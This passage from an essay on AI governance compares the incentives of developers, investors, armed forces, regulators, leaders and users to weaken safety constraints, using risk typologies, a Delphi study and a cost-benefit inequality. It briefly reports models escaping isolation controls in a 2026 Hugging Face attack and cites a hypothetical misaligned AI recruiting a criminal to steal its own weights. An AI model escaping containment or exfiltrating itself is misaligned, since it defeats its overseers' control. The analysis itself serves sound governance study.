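Sceptics have better evidence in lobbying. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). The day Axios published his criticism, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation and endorsed four California bills. He admitted that the company had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now favours, and attributed the change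 to the recent jump in capabilities. He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although the company lobbied against it in 2025. A change of mind after a serious accident is believable, but it would be more believable if the company described its earlier position plainly.

The best reply to the sceptics is that OpenAI acted without waiting for its rivals. It paused twice, paid for the monitoring itself and held back its largest run while Anthropic carried on. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called the August measures a positive sign. Anthropic's later delay was also unilateral, and the company added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve others. All these steps are more expensive than publishing a blog post, so an insincere company would have less reason to take them.

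The sacrifices were still limited. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and launched Astra the following week. It had to repair its systems anyway, because another escape could have harmed it far more than a short delay. The pauses show that a frontier developer will give up weeks of progress without a promise from its rivals. They don't show whether it would give up months, particularly if a competitor overtook it in the meantime.

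## How can the incentives of different actors be compared?

OpenAI loosened some of its safety constraints and tightened others within about a year, so it makes little sense to classify the company as for or against them. The same is true of most of the governments, investors and customers it deals with. Researchers have proposed several typologies of such actors and the risks they create, each for a different purpose, but few show who can weaken a constraint.

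### Sorting by motive, by cause and by power

The simplest typology is a list of actors. *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organisations that might deliberately create a dangerous AI. They include militaries, governments, corporations, malicious hackers, criminals and doomsday cults, as well as people who deny that AI is risky and unethical safety researchers who want to protect their funding. Some categories are based on position and others on motive, so they can overlap. For example, a general who wanted to take over the world would fit two of them.

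A list of motives shows little about who can act on them, and Pistono and Yampolskiy themselves note that goals, resources and competence vary. A doomsday cult may want a catastrophe far more than any company does, but it can't train a frontier model or change a supplier's usage policy, as a defence ministry can through a contract. The list also focuses on malice, so it leaves out investors and customers who weaken a constraint without wishing anyone harm.

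Most other typologies sort harms by their cause. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural causes from misuse and accidents because people who look only for a culprit or a technical fault tend to focus on the last step before the harm and miss earlier chances to prevent it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses four categories, each with its own type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (structural), organisational failures (accidental) and rogue AI (internal, meaning that the problem lies in the AI itself).

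In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind classify risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because a hostile user calls for different defences from a hostile AI. They identify four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. They set structural risks aside on the grounds that a developer can seldom fix them alone. That is reasonable in a paper on technical methods, and they do call for common standards to prevent a race to the bottom. But their safety plan therefore does not deal with the pressures on Google DeepMind itself.

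*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) further divides structural risks by whether social conditions or the technology came first. Social conditions come first when, for example, a race leads a company to release a model before it has finished testing. An example of the technology coming first is when the algorithms that choose posts on social media change how people see politics. In the third category, the two form a feedback loop and make each other worse. Kilian admits that the categories can be hard to tell apart because it isn't always clear which came first.

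Incentives are easier to compare when actors are sorted by power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) sorts four actors (people, the state, enterprises and AI systems) by five kinds of power: economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. It counts some AI systems as actors because of their effects on society, without claiming that they are persons. The scheme makes it easier to see why an army that has no part in training a model can still get the model's restrictions removed, since the army has both money and legal authority. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) similarly proposes assigning responsibility according to each actor's real control over a system, access to information and ability to respond. But the document, whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, leaves out military uses and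 therefore some of the most demanding buyers.

### One attack in several boxes

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that one case can easily fit two or more categories. The table gives one possible reading of the attack under each typology, assuming the House Democrats' account of the staff's earlier warnings is accurate.

| Typology | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | The models did something OpenAI did not intend |
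| | Structure | The release schedule discouraged slower, safer tests |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Organisational failure | Managers did not act on a warning |
| | Race | Rivals made the schedule tight |
| | Rogue AI | The models got past the controls meant to isolate them |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake | It depends on whether the models "knew" that OpenAI would object |
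| | Structural risk | Competition made the test more dangerous |

None of these readings is wrong, and researchers generally accept that their categories overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own parameters. Problems arise when people choose a remedy based on the category alone. They will ask for a better sandbox if they call the attack an accident, or a less rigid release schedule if they call it structural. OpenAI needed both kinds of remedy, as Uber did after its fatal crash.

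Negligence is especially hard to classify. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed disasters caused by carelessness somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out there that people blame Boeing for its 737 MAX accidents, whereas calling a failure "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. A company therefore has some reason to prefer the structural label for its own failures.

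### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which people who work on AI risk compared 24 kinds of risk. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before the Hugging Face attack. Of the 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds.

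For each risk they felt qualified to judge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or less tangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

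One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
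| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, but the experts gave three other risks a higher chance of ending in catastrophe. Its rating was also among those that fell most when the experts assumed pragmatic measures. One expert thought there were "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", and suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it, but was less sure about races between countries. Saeri and colleagues warn that the fall may be partly because higher-rated risks have more room to drop. Only 68 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When all participants could name three top concerns, it was not among the five most common answers.

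The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it. They judged AI users and the public to be highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, but gave them at most moderate responsibility. They put most of the responsibility on governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, and on the developers of general-purpose models, whom they considered moderately to highly vulnerable. They rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among industries, they considered information, national security and finance the most exposed.

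A study like this can show what informed people fear, why they fear it and where they agree. Participants agreed most about the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the ratings of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those of "moderately vulnerable". The study cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and worried people may be more willing to complete three rounds of a survey about AI risk. Only about 4% of the participants who gave an employer worked for a frontier AI company, and about 5% worked for a government, so the panel had few members from the groups it held most responsible.

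The percentages for different risks also overlap. One expert raised the scores for competitive dynamics after reading other people's comments, because severe harms "can be traced back to bad competitive dynamics". That is a fair point, but the same disaster might also count under dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks, so adding the percentages together could count it more than once.

Saeri and colleagues used a single rating of responsibility that combined an actor's ability to address a risk, its duty to do so and its part in causing the harm. They did not ask what each actor stood to gain, which is the biggest gap for a comparison of incentives. Their list of actors also had no separate category for investors, armed forces or the people who run AI companies.

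### Six actors on six dimensions

A comparison can fill this gap if it uses the inequality that describes when an actor gains by weakening a constraint, B + R > s·Δp·H + q·F. Six dimensions cover its terms:

- **Gain from weakening** is B + R, the direct and competitive benefits together.
- **Share of harm borne** is s.
- **Power to weaken** limits Δp, the added probability of harm. An actor that cannot change a constraint adds no risk, however much it would like to.
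- **Ease of detection** is q.
- **Reversibility** affects H, the total harm, because the damage stops growing sooner if someone can restore the constraint.
- **Opposing incentives** include the penalty F and anything that makes B smaller, such as customers or staff who would leave.

The entries below are judgements, and a reasonable person could rate many of them one step higher or lower. "High" is bad for safety in the gain and power columns and good for safety in the other four. "Regulators" means governments when they write rules for the industry. "Leaders" means people at the head of a company, army or state, whose own interests are considered separately from their organisation's.

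| Actor | Gain from weakening | Share of harm borne | Power to weaken | Ease of detection | Reversibility | Opposing incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Investors | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low to medium |
| Armed forces | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Regulators | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
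| Leaders | Low for most, very high for a few | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Users | Low for most, high for some criminals | Medium | Low, but high with open weights | Medium, but low with open weights | High, but low with open weights | Low |

Actors differ in what they would gain from weaker safety constraints. Developers face close rivals and fixed computing bills, and the Pentagon wants both speed and freedom from suppliers' rules. Investors gain only through the companies they own, and Anthropic's investors accepted a warning that profit might not come first. Regulators may win investment or an advantage over a rival state, but they earn nothing directly from a launch. Most users want only an answer to their question. A leader usually gains little beyond what the organisation gains, unless he wants power for himself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds a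 less sinister possibility, that people become blind to a risk because they want to see their own decisions as right. Such a leader gains nothing unusual but underestimates the added risk, Δp.

**Share of harm.** Developers and investors can lose only what they own, which is little compared with the harm a catastrophe would cause. Armed forces bear more, but mainly when the victims are their own soldiers. The regulators' rating is the most debatable in this column, because their citizens suffer the harm but the officials who relaxed a rule may have left office by then. One participant in the Delphi study wrote that governance actors "aren't vulnerable to governance failures, they are responsible for it". The medium rating for users is an average of the honest majority, who are exposed to harm, and fraudsters, who pass nearly all of it on to their victims.

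Actors differ in how much power they have to weaken safety constraints. Developers control their models, governments control the laws that bind developers, and leaders give the orders in their own organisations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that an engineer could also insert a backdoor, so this power does not always depend on rank. Armed forces can remove restrictions from the models they buy but not from those the public uses. Investors' influence varies. Anthropic's public shareholders have little say, while Microsoft helped to restore Altman as chief executive of OpenAI. Users have power only over models they can download.

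**Detection.** Anyone can read a law or compare two versions of a safety framework, but it is much harder to see how a developer trains and uses its models internally. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, an investor can press a company privately without leaving a public record, and tests might never detect a model's secret loyalty. Official reporting does not yet provide this information. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries as of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

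Actors can be compared by how easily their decisions can be reversed. A developer can switch a filter back on but cannot recall model parameters it has published. Investors can relax a milestone, though a contract for computing power may bind a company for longer. A ministry can renegotiate a clause and a legislature can restore a law, but neither can undo harm that happened in the meantime. A leader's seizure of power is the hardest to reverse because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, an automated army could also put down later uprisings.

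Actors also differ in their incentives to keep safety constraints. Lawsuits, business customers and worried staff push developers towards caution. Military commanders need predictable weapons, and legislators fear being blamed for a disaster. Investors' incentives depend on how long they plan to stay invested and what else they own. Leaders have the weakest incentives for caution, because a board or court restrains them only while they do not control it. Users rarely defend a filter that gets in their way.

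### How the order changes with the question

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake because the dimensions interact. An actor does little or no harm if it has only the motive to weaken safety constraints or only the power to do so. Which actor ranks first depends on the question being asked.

| Question | Near the top | Near the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants weaker constraints most? | Armed forces, frontier developers | Most leaders as individuals, ordinary users |
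| Who could do the most damage? | Leaders, then frontier developers and armed forces | Users of models they cannot download |
| Whose incentives are easiest to change? | Honest users, frontier developers | Leaders who want power for themselves |

Armed forces and developers want weaker constraints most because their reasons recur, for armed forces with every purchase and for developers with every release. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) observes that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, although building a powerful model is different from removing its safeguards. Armed forces may care more about the right to decide how they use AI than about any particular use, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

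Leaders could do the most damage, though few of them may want to do any, because they have great power and their actions are unlikely to be detected or reversed. Small actors can also matter when any one of them can act alone. Hendrycks and colleagues note in their 2023 overview that if several research groups could publish a dangerous model, the least cautious may decide for everyone. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging that a dangerous model is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

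Tiered access gives many honest users what they need without weakening the public filter. Developers are few, fairly visible and sensitive to money. In the worked example of the inequality, raising the expected penalty from 1 to just over 4 would have changed the actor's decision. A penalty for the company would probably change investors' incentives too, because it also lowers the value of their shares.

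A would-be dictator is much harder to deter. Suppose he values sole power at 1,000 and has a one-in-four chance of getting it, so his expected gain is 250. The courts can punish him only if he fails, which happens three times out of four. To be deterred, he would have to value avoiding punishment at more than 333. In his case, it makes more sense to limit power, for example by giving several institutions a say over who can change a model's training, than to raise penalties.

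### When one actor's demand becomes another's pressure

A table lists each actor separately, but the terms in one actor's inequality often depend on what another has done. When the Pentagon asked suppliers to accept any lawful use, it offered each of them a contract, which is part of B. Once a rival accepted the clause, R rose for the others, because refusing would now strengthen a competitor. Suppose a supplier expects that dropping a ban would win it a contract worth 8 but lose it 12 in staff, reputation and possible harm. It keeps the ban. If a rival could use the same contract to win another 6 of the supplier's business, dropping the ban becomes worth 14, and the supplier drops it, even though the Pentagon has not raised its offer and the rival has not contacted the supplier.

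Customer demand can also push providers toward more safety. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot built on another company's language model. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, the agencies lose customers, so they will pay more for a safer model. The provider therefore gains from safety work even in Tsoy's main model, where it faces no legal liability or harm to its own reputation. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures, not catastrophic ones. Buyers push providers to prevent the failures they themselves fear, which for an army include a refusal in battle.

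Armed forces also put pressure on each other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. If both sides hold this cautious position, one mistaken report about the other may be enough to start both of them building such weapons. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine leaders who must choose between a 10% chance of human extinction and a 99% chance of losing a war. If taking the extinction risk would otherwise prevent defeat, they will take it whenever they think defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example shows how a rival's choice can lead people to accept a terrible risk they don't want to take.

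Developers and governments can weaken constraints together. Some companies promoted the story of a race with China, officials then cited the race to justify lighter rules, and Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. This resembles Kilian's feedback loop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts growing incentives to use influence in one part of society to gain it in another, as a company does when it spends its profits on elections. Saeri and colleagues worry that the two groups the experts held most responsible could fail at the same time instead of making up for each other. But the loop can also strengthen constraints, as when OpenAI asked California to require its rivals to adopt safeguards that OpenAI already had.

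One developer's decision can also change how effective another's safeguards are. Grey and Segerie point out that strong security at one company protects much less if its competitors release systems that attackers can exploit. Δp then falls for the careful company, which gives it a reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI's clause on rivals allows for this kind of reason.
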